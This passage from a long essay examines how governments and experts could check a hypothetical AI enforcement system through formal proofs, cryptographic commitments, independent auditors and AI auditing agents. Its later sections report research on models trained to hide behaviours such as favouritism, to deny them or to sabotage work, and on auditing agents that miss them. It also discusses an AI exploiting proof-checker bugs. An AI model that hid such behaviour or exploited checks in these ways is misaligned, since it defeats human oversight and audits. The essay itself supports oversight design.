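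It is hard to say how many people have read the rest. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. According to Xena, nobody had done this systematically by mid-November, although the post gives no reason to expect failures. A commentator quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) found most, and perhaps all, of the papers hard to read even for experts, but predicted that people would eventually read and understand the proofs.

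These readers had better reasons to check the files than most governments would have to check an enforcer's proofs. The problems were famous, the files were free, and anyone who found a serious mistake would have earned some credit. Five weeks still wasn't enough for them to compare a few hundred statements with the papers.

### What reading a formal statement requires

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena shows how a one-line formal version can look right but be false. Someone might write that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A Lean expert would spot the error almost at once, but an intelligent official without training in Lean almost certainly wouldn't.

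Longer statements are much harder to check. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet contain. The company Axiom used AI to formalise a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of a certain kind of symmetry. The meaning of the theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that formalising everything as quickly as possible could do lasting damage.

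Xena argues that the best evidence that Axiom's definitions are right is that Axiom proved the theorem. This makes sense in mathematics, because the classification is so exact that a wrong definition would probably have made it false, and so impossible to prove. For an enforcement AI, a successful proof would be much weaker evidence. Leaving the date out of the warrant rule makes compliance easier to prove, so an easy proof may mean that the specification requires too little.

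The Riemann hypothesis is a more encouraging example. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of this conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which had been open since 1859. The proof has 17 million lines. At the pace of the Rice students who searched a voting program for planted flaws, one person would need more than 160 years to read it. Yet a day later, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers certified that it was correct. They had checked four things:

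1. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same proof file.
3. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was Mathlib's statement and not a similar one.
4. Several checkers, by different programmers and in different languages, accepted the file.

Capable outsiders can evidently check a formal proof quickly with help from AI. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, used Anthropic's Claude Code to run the checks, and one independent checker verified the whole proof in about 28 minutes. But the volunteers could work this fast only because other people had agreed on the statement before there was a proof. An enforcer's charter could likewise require governments to agree on and publish the specification before anyone proves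 that the code satisfies it.

A small state may also need help with computing power. Xena reports that Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem wouldn't compile on an ordinary machine, and compiled only after Anthropic lent a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A ministry shouldn't have to borrow a computer from the enforcer it is checking. Compiling a proof also means running code that its author wrote, which could delete files or do worse. The volunteers who checked the Riemann proof ran their checkers on an inert copy, and a government receiving proofs from a superintelligence would have even more reason to do that.

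### Bugs in the checker

Even a small, trusted program can have a bug. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about a simple procedure for changing whole numbers. Lean accepted the proof, but it was wrong. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel had skipped one check. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the false proof, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers issued a fix an hour after receiving a report of the problem.

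Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel let through. Two days later, de Moura reported several. An OpenAI researcher had used an AI specialised in computer security to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. Independent checkers therefore seem to help, though the Collatz case shows that one false proof can get past two of them.

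By October, Lean came with a checker called con-leche that had its own formal proof of consistency. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) says this eliminates programming mistakes in the checker, but the compiler could still introduce errors, and the proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent. Errors can also occur outside the checker. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) describes a bug in Lean's text handling that made a nonsensical proof appear on screen with check marks beside it.

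Breitner hasn't seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to. An enforcement AI would have a stronger motive to try than most AI agents, and could study every public checker in advance. In response, a group of states could write their own checker and keep it secret. They could also store every proof file and check it again whenever the checkers improved, which would take little effort and might expose an old deception.

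### Proofs about a secret rule

An enforcer may have good reasons not to publish a rule, since violators who knew the exact threshold could keep their confidence scores just above it and avoid a shutdown. "Accountable Algorithms", a 2017 law review article by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, describes how outsiders could still confirm that an authority applied the same fixed rule to everyone. A tax office, for instance, might want to keep secret how it selects people to audit while proving that it didn't pick anyone out of spite.

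The first tool is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope:

1. The enforcer writes down its rule and adds a long random number.
2. It publishes the hash of the two together.
3. If a court later orders it to reveal the rule and the number, anyone who sees them can recalculate the hash and confirm that the rule hasn't changed.

The random number is essential. If the only secret were a threshold between 0.00 and 1.00, a violator could hash all 101 two-decimal values and see which one matched.

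The second tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ana has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and wants to convince Ben, who can't tell red from green, that they differ. Ben hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or not, and shows them again. Ana says whether he swapped them, and they repeat this 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, Ana could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. If she is right every time, Ben is convinced that the balls differ, but still doesn't know which one is red.

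Modern versions replace the questions and answers with a file that anyone can check. In the shutdown case, the enforcer could commit to its rule and the sensor readings, then prove that applying the rule to those readings led to a shutdown. It could also prove that it had applied the rule to every data centre on a registered list and had shut down every one whose confidence score fell below the threshold. This would largely answer the small state's main question, whether the enforcer had tolerated the same score elsewhere, without revealing anyone's readings.

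Kroll and colleagues call the consistent use of a fixed rule "procedural regularity". It is worth having, but a consistently applied rule can still be unfair. The sealed rule might set a threshold of 0.50 for one country and 0.20 for all the others, and the enforcer could truthfully prove that it had followed the rule. Governments should also demand a proof that the rule doesn't take the country as an input. Even then, the rule could use a substitute, such as whether the local electricity supply runs at 50 or 60 hertz. The readings could also be false. And a zero-knowledge proof about a large neural network takes far more computing than running the network.

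### The Swiss Post voting system

These methods can also fail in ways that very few people would notice. In 2019, Swiss Post was preparing an online voting system bought from the Spanish company Scytl. Several servers in turn shuffled the encrypted ballots and re-encrypted them, so that nobody could link a ballot to a voter. Each server had to supply a zero-knowledge proof that it had only reordered the ballots and not replaced any.

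That proof relied on commitments, which are meant to fix a value without revealing it. The commitments were built from large numbers that the servers had to choose at random. Anyone who knew a hidden relationship between those numbers could commit to one value and later reveal another. The system didn't require the servers to prove that they had chosen the numbers at random, so a dishonest insider could have changed votes and produced a proof that passed every check.

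Swiss Post published the code in February 2019 and invited people to attack the system. Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague announced the flaw in March, and other researchers found it independently. Lewis, Pereira and Teague soon found a second flaw, in the proof that the servers had decrypted the ballots correctly. Swiss Post pointed out that an attacker would have needed access to Swiss Post's computers, but it withdrew the system. A rebuilt version came into use only in 2023.

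Disclosure partly succeeded, because outsiders found the problem within weeks and the authority acted. But Swiss Post said that Scytl had known about the first flaw since 2017 and had not fully corrected it, so private review had not been enough. The people who found the problem were specialists in a small field. The German court required that citizens be able to check voting computers, but most citizens could not have checked these proofs, and neither could most professional programmers. If someone had altered the result, a government running the official verification software would still have seen a valid proof.

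### What a specification could cover

The easiest properties to specify concern the enforcer's own steps. Designers could prove that the gate waits for a court to sign a warrant and writes to the log before sending an order, that it never exceeds three shutdowns a day, and that it stops when enough states signal to suspend it. These proofs can hold whatever the neural network recommends, because they can treat its output as an arbitrary number.

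Claims about the outside world are much harder to prove. No proof about the code can show that a sensor is working or that there are no secret data centres. Designers also can't define a pathogen laboratory exactly enough to separate it from every vaccine factory, so they can't prove that a network recognises pathogen laboratories.

Proportionality, the principle that an action should do no more harm than its purpose justifies, is difficult in another way. The designers could write it as a formula, such as requiring that a shutdown be expected to cause fewer deaths than it prevents. Suppose shutting down the small state's data centre would disrupt its hospitals and cause 50 deaths. The enforcer estimates a one-in-a-million chance that the chips would otherwise contribute to a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people. That is 8,000 expected deaths, so the shutdown passes easily. It would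 still pass if the enforcer had overestimated the chance a hundredfold, since the true figure would be 80 expected deaths. The enforcer could correctly prove that it obeyed the formula, even though the formula would permit almost any shutdown.

Simpler limits that tend to keep actions proportionate would probably be better. The enforcer might have to warn a government before cutting power, try an inspection first unless it declares an emergency, and leave a hospital's own computers running. A program could check all of these. The rules would sometimes produce the wrong result, such as when someone hides a dangerous training run in a hospital, so a court should be able to make exceptions and award compensation when an action that met every rule was still excessive.

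## Can experts read on everyone else's behalf?

A court deciding whether a shutdown was excessive would need to know what else the enforcement AI could have done. Few judges could work that out from a specification and a log, so they would probably ask an expert, as most governments would. People already rely on experts this way when they take a medicine that a regulator has approved. But there have to be enough experts, they have to be free to give unwelcome answers, and people who can't follow their reasoning have to decide which of them to believe.

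### A shortage of auditors

People who audit AI companies are the closest thing today to expert readers of an enforcer's files. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that many American lawmakers want independent organisations to monitor these companies, but that too few people have the skills to do it. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of those skills, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical questions or the related ones about how companies govern themselves. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that designs standards for AI audits, is more hopeful but calls ongoing auditing very demanding.

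The best-known evaluator, METR, names 25 technical staff on its website, though it may have more. AVERI was raising money for a staff of about 14 when it launched in January 2026. Some governments have larger teams. Britain's AI Security Institute said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff, but they do research as well as evaluations.

Demand could easily exceed these numbers. A bill in Massachusetts would require independent evaluations of the catastrophic risks from AI models roughly every four months, as well as yearly audits of whether companies follow their own safety practices. The evaluator Apollo Research is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). If every evaluation took that much work, five companies would need 15 evaluations a year, which would keep 30 people busy full time. That is more than all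 the technical staff METR names, and the yearly audits would require additional people.

Experts would have only one enforcement AI to examine, but governments wouldn't all accept the same team. If each of 190 governments wanted its own team of six, they would need 1,140 experts in total. Twelve groups of governments, each sharing a team, would need 72, which seems achievable.

Six people might not be enough for a team, though. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team should match the development team role for role, because otherwise some of the developers' work goes unchecked. An enforcer's auditors would need to understand chips, sensors, pathogens and treaty law as well as neural networks.

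Experts would also need the right kind of access. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Chiodo says that giving auditors a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing, because they can't get anything done either way. At two minutes a document, reading them all would take one person about 17 years of full-time work. The engineer who chose a threshold could explain it in an hour, so Chiodo wants auditors to have access mainly to people. That access would be harder to arrange for an enforcement AI. Ten years after its launch, many of its designers would have moved on, and if it had rewritten parts of its own software, perhaps only the AI could explain the changes.

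Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate AI. If an evaluator costs $500,000 a year, including equipment, that would pay for about 800 evaluators for the five years. But money can't shorten their training by much, and half of it would come from Anthropic, which some of them will evaluate.

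Some of the closest public reading comes from commentators with no official role. Mowshowitz writes long reviews of new system cards. He also compared OpenAI's agreements with its outside evaluators to an earlier pledge by its chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. The agreements offered less. Both statements were public, so anyone who remembered the first could have spotted the difference. An enforcer would benefit from readers like this, whom it couldn't dismiss. However, they can read only what is public, and nobody would be obliged to replace them if they stopped.

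### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An expert who can find a problem may still have reasons not to report it. The best evidence on how to change this comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran it with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in 2013.

Gujarat required certain factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year and report it to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client. The researchers took 473 factories and randomly chose about half of them for a new arrangement, with four changes:

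1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of their readings for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, were over the legal limit, but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limits. The factories also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

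Some audit firms worked under both arrangements, and they too reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore came at least partly from the incentives, not just from a better choice of auditors. But the researchers introduced several changes together, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed. The factories also had to take the reports seriously because the regulator could shut factories down.

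An enforcer's charter could include most of this. Member states could pay into a fund that pays auditors fixed fees, and a lottery could decide which auditor examined which shutdown. Repeat checks would work well for anything a second person can measure, such as the number of chips in a building or the power they draw. They would work less well for judgements, because two honest auditors could disagree about whether a confidence score of 0.31 was reasonable, and no measurement could settle it.

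### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies show what can happen when auditors depend on the people they assess. The agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but from the 1970s the large agencies charged the borrowers instead. In the years before the financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and needed high ratings to sell them. A bank could approach several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating.

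The official American inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that the agency Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. In a 2007 message that investigators made public, an analyst at the rival agency Standard & Poor's joked that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it."

Payment is only part of the explanation, because the agencies' models also underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide, and some banks lost their own money by making the same mistake. Borrowers had also paid for the ratings of ordinary company bonds for decades without a comparable disaster. One likely reason is that thousands of companies issue bonds, so an agency could offend one without losing much business, whereas a small number of banks arranged a large share of the mortgage deals.

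An organisation that audited only the enforcer would lose all its income if it lost that contract, so the enforcer should have no say in hiring, retaining or dismissing its auditors.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

The leading AI companies are now inviting evaluators to work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that a METR team has begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators see the unpublished material and tell the public what they conclude.

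METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest because it takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use large amounts of free computing credit from the companies. Most of the criticism concerns personal ties. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under accountants' independence rules, and adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

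Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that a lead investigator of a security incident at OpenAI is married to a researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that the appointment came after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also left to join METR.

Written standards don't yet deal with these ties very well. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Its checklist covers whether an evaluator works for the company at the time of the evaluation, but not recent jobs or job offers. One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing it, and the checklist answer was still "No". METR disclosed the job discussions itself, in documents Bak-Coleman links to, but the standard didn't prevent the conflict. Scientific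 journals are often stricter. *PNAS*, which Bak-Coleman cites, asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous four years.

Auditors who work inside a company could form new ties to it. Chiodo worries that auditors with a badge and a desk will go to staff drinks on Fridays and start to see the employees as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law quoted by Krywko, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo's two pieces of advice are hard to combine, because auditors need to talk to people but may come to like them. Moving auditors to another client every year or two would help, though they would take much of their knowledge of the system with them.

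These ties don't show that anyone has softened a finding, and at least one published assessment suggests that embedded evaluators can be useful. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR read the private version of the report, in which the central estimate was only just below two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", a point no outsider could have made from the public version.

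But readers could check little of METR's own conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to say so, and to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, although they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. Readers would have had to rely heavily on METR's judgement to choose between those figures.

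Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Under the same terms, an enforcer's auditor might learn from an engineer that someone had lowered a threshold for one country, but without confirmation or independent evidence, the auditor could tell the public only that there was a question it couldn't answer.

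A rule that excluded everyone with ties to AI companies would exclude many of the people who can do the work. Bak-Coleman describes a less drastic rule that American heart specialists use when they write treatment guidelines. An expert with a relevant financial tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations that tie affects. An enforcer's former engineers could likewise explain its code to an audit team but not vote on the team's findings.

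### When two auditors disagree

Suppose two auditors examine the hypothetical shutdown and publish opposite findings. Alder says the score of 0.31 was right, because the data centre used more power than its declared tasks required. Birch says a software update had made the neural network misread the data centre's new cooling system. The ministry's two engineers can't settle the disagreement by themselves, and the minister understands less than they do.

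In his 1985 paper "Epistemic Dependence", the philosopher John Hardwig argued that someone in the minister's position can still have a rational belief. If the minister has good reasons to think that Birch has good reasons for its conclusion, then the minister has good reasons to accept it too, even without seeing or being able to understand Birch's evidence. Hardwig pointed out that experts depend on one another in the same way. One example was a physics paper with 99 authors, which needed more time and more kinds of expertise than any one of them had.

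A layperson who can't assess an expert's argument may reasonably ask whether the expert has an interest in the answer or is protecting a colleague, though people who can assess the argument would usually be wrong to reject it because of who is making it. The disputes about METR's marriages and job offers are therefore relevant, because such facts are among the few that most readers can check.

Hardwig's argument doesn't tell the minister what to do when Alder and Birch both seem competent. Alvin Goldman took up this problem in 2001, in "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?", and listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

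1. The arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
2. Whether other experts agree with them
3. What other experts think of their competence, including their qualifications
4. Their interests and biases
5. Their track records

The minister could start by asking Alder and Birch to reply to each other in public. Goldman thinks novices can learn something from how a debate goes, even if they can't follow the technical points. If Birch showed that the score had dropped on the day of the update, and Alder never explained why, the minister would have some reason to favour Birch. But judging the auditors this way also rewards the better debater, and either auditor could now use AI to write fluent replies.

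Agreement from others is easy to misread. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says. Their agreement is no evidence that the guru is right, because they would have agreed even if the guru were wrong. Similarly, ten more auditors who supported Alder after reading only Alder's report would add very little evidence. Their support would mean much more if they had each analysed the readings themselves, unless they had all used the same faulty software. So the minister should ask how each of the ten reached its view.

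Qualifications are less useful in AI auditing than they would be in an older profession, because there is no agreed standard for what a rigorous audit involves. A certificate might show little more than that someone attended a course. The field is also so small that the people who judge an auditor's competence are likely to be former colleagues.

The minister can investigate the auditors' interests without technical knowledge, by asking who paid for each report and whether Alder hopes for more work from the enforcer. Birch may have interests too, such as funding from governments that want a weaker enforcer. But a biased auditor can still be right, so this evidence should affect how closely the minister checks each report more than which one the minister believes.

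Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence a novice can get. People who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether a predicted eclipse happens. Alder and Birch could each predict what would happen if a laboratory reran the readings on the software from before the update. Birch should expect a score above 0.50, and Alder should expect about 0.31 again. A higher score might not end the dispute, because the update could have corrected an old mistake, but Alder would then have to defend that claim.

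A single prediction isn't much of a track record. An outside body could build each auditor's record faster by planting mistakes in the files it gave them, then publishing how many each one found and how many false alarms it raised. Even with these results, the minister wouldn't know whether either auditor would recognise a new kind of abuse.

### Regulators, courts and state auditors

Disclosure can fall between full publication and complete secrecy. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that different audiences should receive different information, sometimes in stages or through an intermediary. They also warn against accepting an organisation's reasons for secrecy at face value, because it may say that disclosure would help people cheat its system when it really wants to hide bad decisions.

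One proposal is to start with facts that are fairly safe to publish, such as how often a system makes mistakes about different groups. If the pattern looks suspicious, the organisation has to explain it or disclose more. An enforcer could publish the share of shutdowns in each country that inspectors later found to be unjustified. If the share were 2% for countries on the Executive Council and 15% for all others, the enforcer would have to justify the difference or open the files to an auditor. Violators would learn very little from these figures. But the enforcer shouldn't decide which shutdowns were mistakes.

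California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, gives the public and state officials different information. Large AI developers have to publish a framework describing how they have incorporated recognised standards and best practices (California Governor's Office, 2025). They also publish reports on their models, from which they may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. *SB 53* requires them to send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and to report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. State officials can share incident reports with the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but the public can't obtain them through a records request, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

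Disclosure to experts gives the sensitive material to people who can act on it, provided they understand it. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer et al., 2026), supports the approach but says that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI. The report's list of contributors also shows how small the field is. One of its writers now works for the Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic, while a member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

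Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that requires AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York have no such requirement. The Illinois law also has rules on auditors' access and on publishing their results, which LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarises.

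But the developer chooses the auditor, the same arrangement that produced so many false reports in Gujarat. Irwin adds that the audits measure companies against their own promises, so a company that promises little can pass easily. The largest penalty is $3 million, less than 0.6% of yearly revenue for even the smallest company covered. A company might still care a good deal about the embarrassment of failing an audit.

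Other states are deciding who may work as an auditor. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes a California law that requires anyone offering AI audits to join a state register, and another that starts work on standards for auditors. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. A register could keep out incompetent firms, but it wouldn't stop a company from choosing the most lenient firm on it.

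A court can avoid that problem by choosing the expert itself. The International Court of Justice did this in one of its first cases, after two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in 1946 and 44 sailors died. Albania said it knew nothing about the mines. The court appointed naval officers from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, who went to the coast and tested what lookouts there could see and hear at night. They found that a normal watch would have noticed a ship laying the mines. The court relied on their conclusion when it ruled against Albania in 1949.

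The shutdown case would suit this method well because it concerns one event, and a court could pick engineers from countries with no stake in it. The small state and the enforcer could both question the engineers before the court ruled. But the process is slow and depends on the loser's cooperation. Albania didn't pay the compensation for more than 40 years, and an enforcement AI could be much harder to compel.

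| Expert reader | Who chooses the reader | What the reader sees | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | The state | Summaries of internal risks and reports of serious incidents | Frameworks and model reports, with redactions |
| Auditors under the Illinois law | The AI company | Evidence about whether the company complies | Whatever results the law requires the company to publish |
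| Experts appointed by a court | The court | Evidence about one dispute | Usually the ruling and the main reasons for it |

An enforcer would probably need more than one of these. A standing regulator could monitor its general conduct, including favours that no injured party would complain about, and court-appointed experts could examine particular disputes. Auditors could do most of the routine checking if the treaty body assigned and paid them, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

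### Should the evidence be public too?

Under all of these arrangements, the public has to accept an expert's judgement about evidence it can't see. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, objects to relying on such judgements. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, because the science of how humans might lose control of AI is too immature for anyone to certify that a system is safe. Cotra would also rather have investigators produce new evidence than verify AI companies' safety claims, because those claims are often too vague to prove or disprove.

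Publication would also let outsiders evaluate the evaluators. If an evaluator spends three months inside a company and publishes only a one-line verdict, hardly anyone can tell whether the investigation was good, so a company could choose a friendly evaluator without much risk. If the evaluator also publishes its methods and evidence, other scientists can spot a weak investigation. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluator wasn't lying, but they could dispute its interpretation. This comes close to what O'Neill wants from an audit, which is evidence that helps people decide whether trust is deserved.

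Cotra accepts that some evidence will have to stay private, and METR's report on the OpenAI incident left out the instructions its staff had given to AI models, as well as their code. Six weeks after the essay, METR published its assessment of Anthropic with most of the best evidence removed. METR would presumably have published more if it could, so this doesn't refute Cotra's argument. It does show that an evaluator can't be this open unless the company agrees or somebody can overrule it.

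An enforcement AI would have no competitors, so it couldn't cite commercial harm as a reason for secrecy, but publishing its detection methods could help violators. That risk should fade as the methods go out of date. A charter could therefore require that auditors get the full evidence immediately and that the public get it after two years, unless a court agreed that publishing it was still dangerous. The small state couldn't wait that long to contest its own shutdown. But by the time it next had to choose between Alder and Birch, outside experts could have checked older reports from both against the published evidence, and the minister could see which had usually been right.

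## Can AI systems audit an enforcement AI for us?

The minister who has to choose between Alder and Birch could also ask an AI. It could read all 40 million log entries before the five-day deadline, it would probably cost much less than a team of six experts, and every government could have its own copy. It would add more than anything else to what the ministry's two engineers can do. But the minister would then be relying on a second AI to check the first, and would need a reason to think the second would catch the first one's errors.

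### Searching code

AI systems are already good at finding mistakes in software. In August 2025, the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a two-year contest in which seven teams' AI systems searched 54 million lines of code without human help. Together, the systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted in the code, or 86%, and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

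Later models have done well at finding security flaws in software that people depend on. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports at least 129,000 flaws verified through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders.

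These totals don't show how many flaws the systems missed, because nobody knows how many Firefox still has. The DARPA contest did measure this, but its 86% is the share that seven systems found together, and each one alone presumably found a smaller share. An AI search of an enforcer's code that found nothing would therefore prove as little as a human review with the same result.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

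An auditor has to learn about an enforcement AI mainly by questioning it and watching what it does, because its neural network can't be searched line by line. Auditing agents are AI systems that audit other AI models this way. Researchers test these agents by training models to misbehave in a known way and seeing whether the agents discover the misbehavior.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had been further trained not to admit it. The auditing agent questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which used another AI to write many varied pieces of text for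 the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Other tools made the agent worse by sending it after false leads. On the hardest type of model to audit, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

One of the hidden behaviours resembles an enforcer that favours a particular country. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. An agent that could only talk to the model rarely noticed. Another approach used a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation. The imagined users kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. This is encouraging, but an enforcer's auditors wouldn't know beforehand which tool would work.

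The agent in these tests was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one would probably do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted through narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop in less obvious ways. Every model also had something to find, so the main results include no false-alarm rate, even though an agent that has to make ten guesses will make them about an honest enforcer too.

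*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) did measure false alarms. AI companies let customers train commercial models further on their own data, and some could use this to remove a model's safeguards. The paper tested an AI agent meant to detect such misuse, which could inspect the customer's data and compare the model before and after the training. With the best set of tools, the agent caught 56.2% of the harmful models and raised a false alarm in 1% of the audits of harmless ones. The 1% is a rough figure because it comes from 100 audits of only five models.

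Even a 1% false-alarm rate matters when real abuses are rare. Suppose governments used an agent this accurate on 1,000 updates to an enforcer, one of which was malicious. They would get about ten false alarms and have a 56% chance of catching the malicious update, so only about one alarm in 19 would be real. Governments could investigate ten alarms, but after nine had turned up nothing, some might not investigate the tenth.

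The most impressive result so far relied on a person to interpret an AI auditor's tests. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts. Bowman, who didn't know which models were saboteurs, had two hours to study the results and classified all five models correctly.

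The agent's summaries and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. It had noticed sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts but left this out of its overall reports, apparently because so many other transcripts showed milder misbehaviour. AI readers, too, can evidently lose an important fact in a long file. Bowman found the missing evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and Bowman does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, so most governments should expect worse results.

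### 37,966 findings and 629 fixes

Once AI makes reading faster, the work of checking and acting on the findings takes up most of the time. Anthropic has published a ledger of flaws that its models found in open-source software, and Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
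| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by those maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

The stages are not a strict sequence, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without outside review. It says human review is the slowest step, and that it still has to report many flaws that people have confirmed.

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives a lower number of fixes. The ledger marks 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 629 counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while the 217 counts entries with the status "fixed". By either count, maintainers have fixed only a small share of the flaws reported to them.

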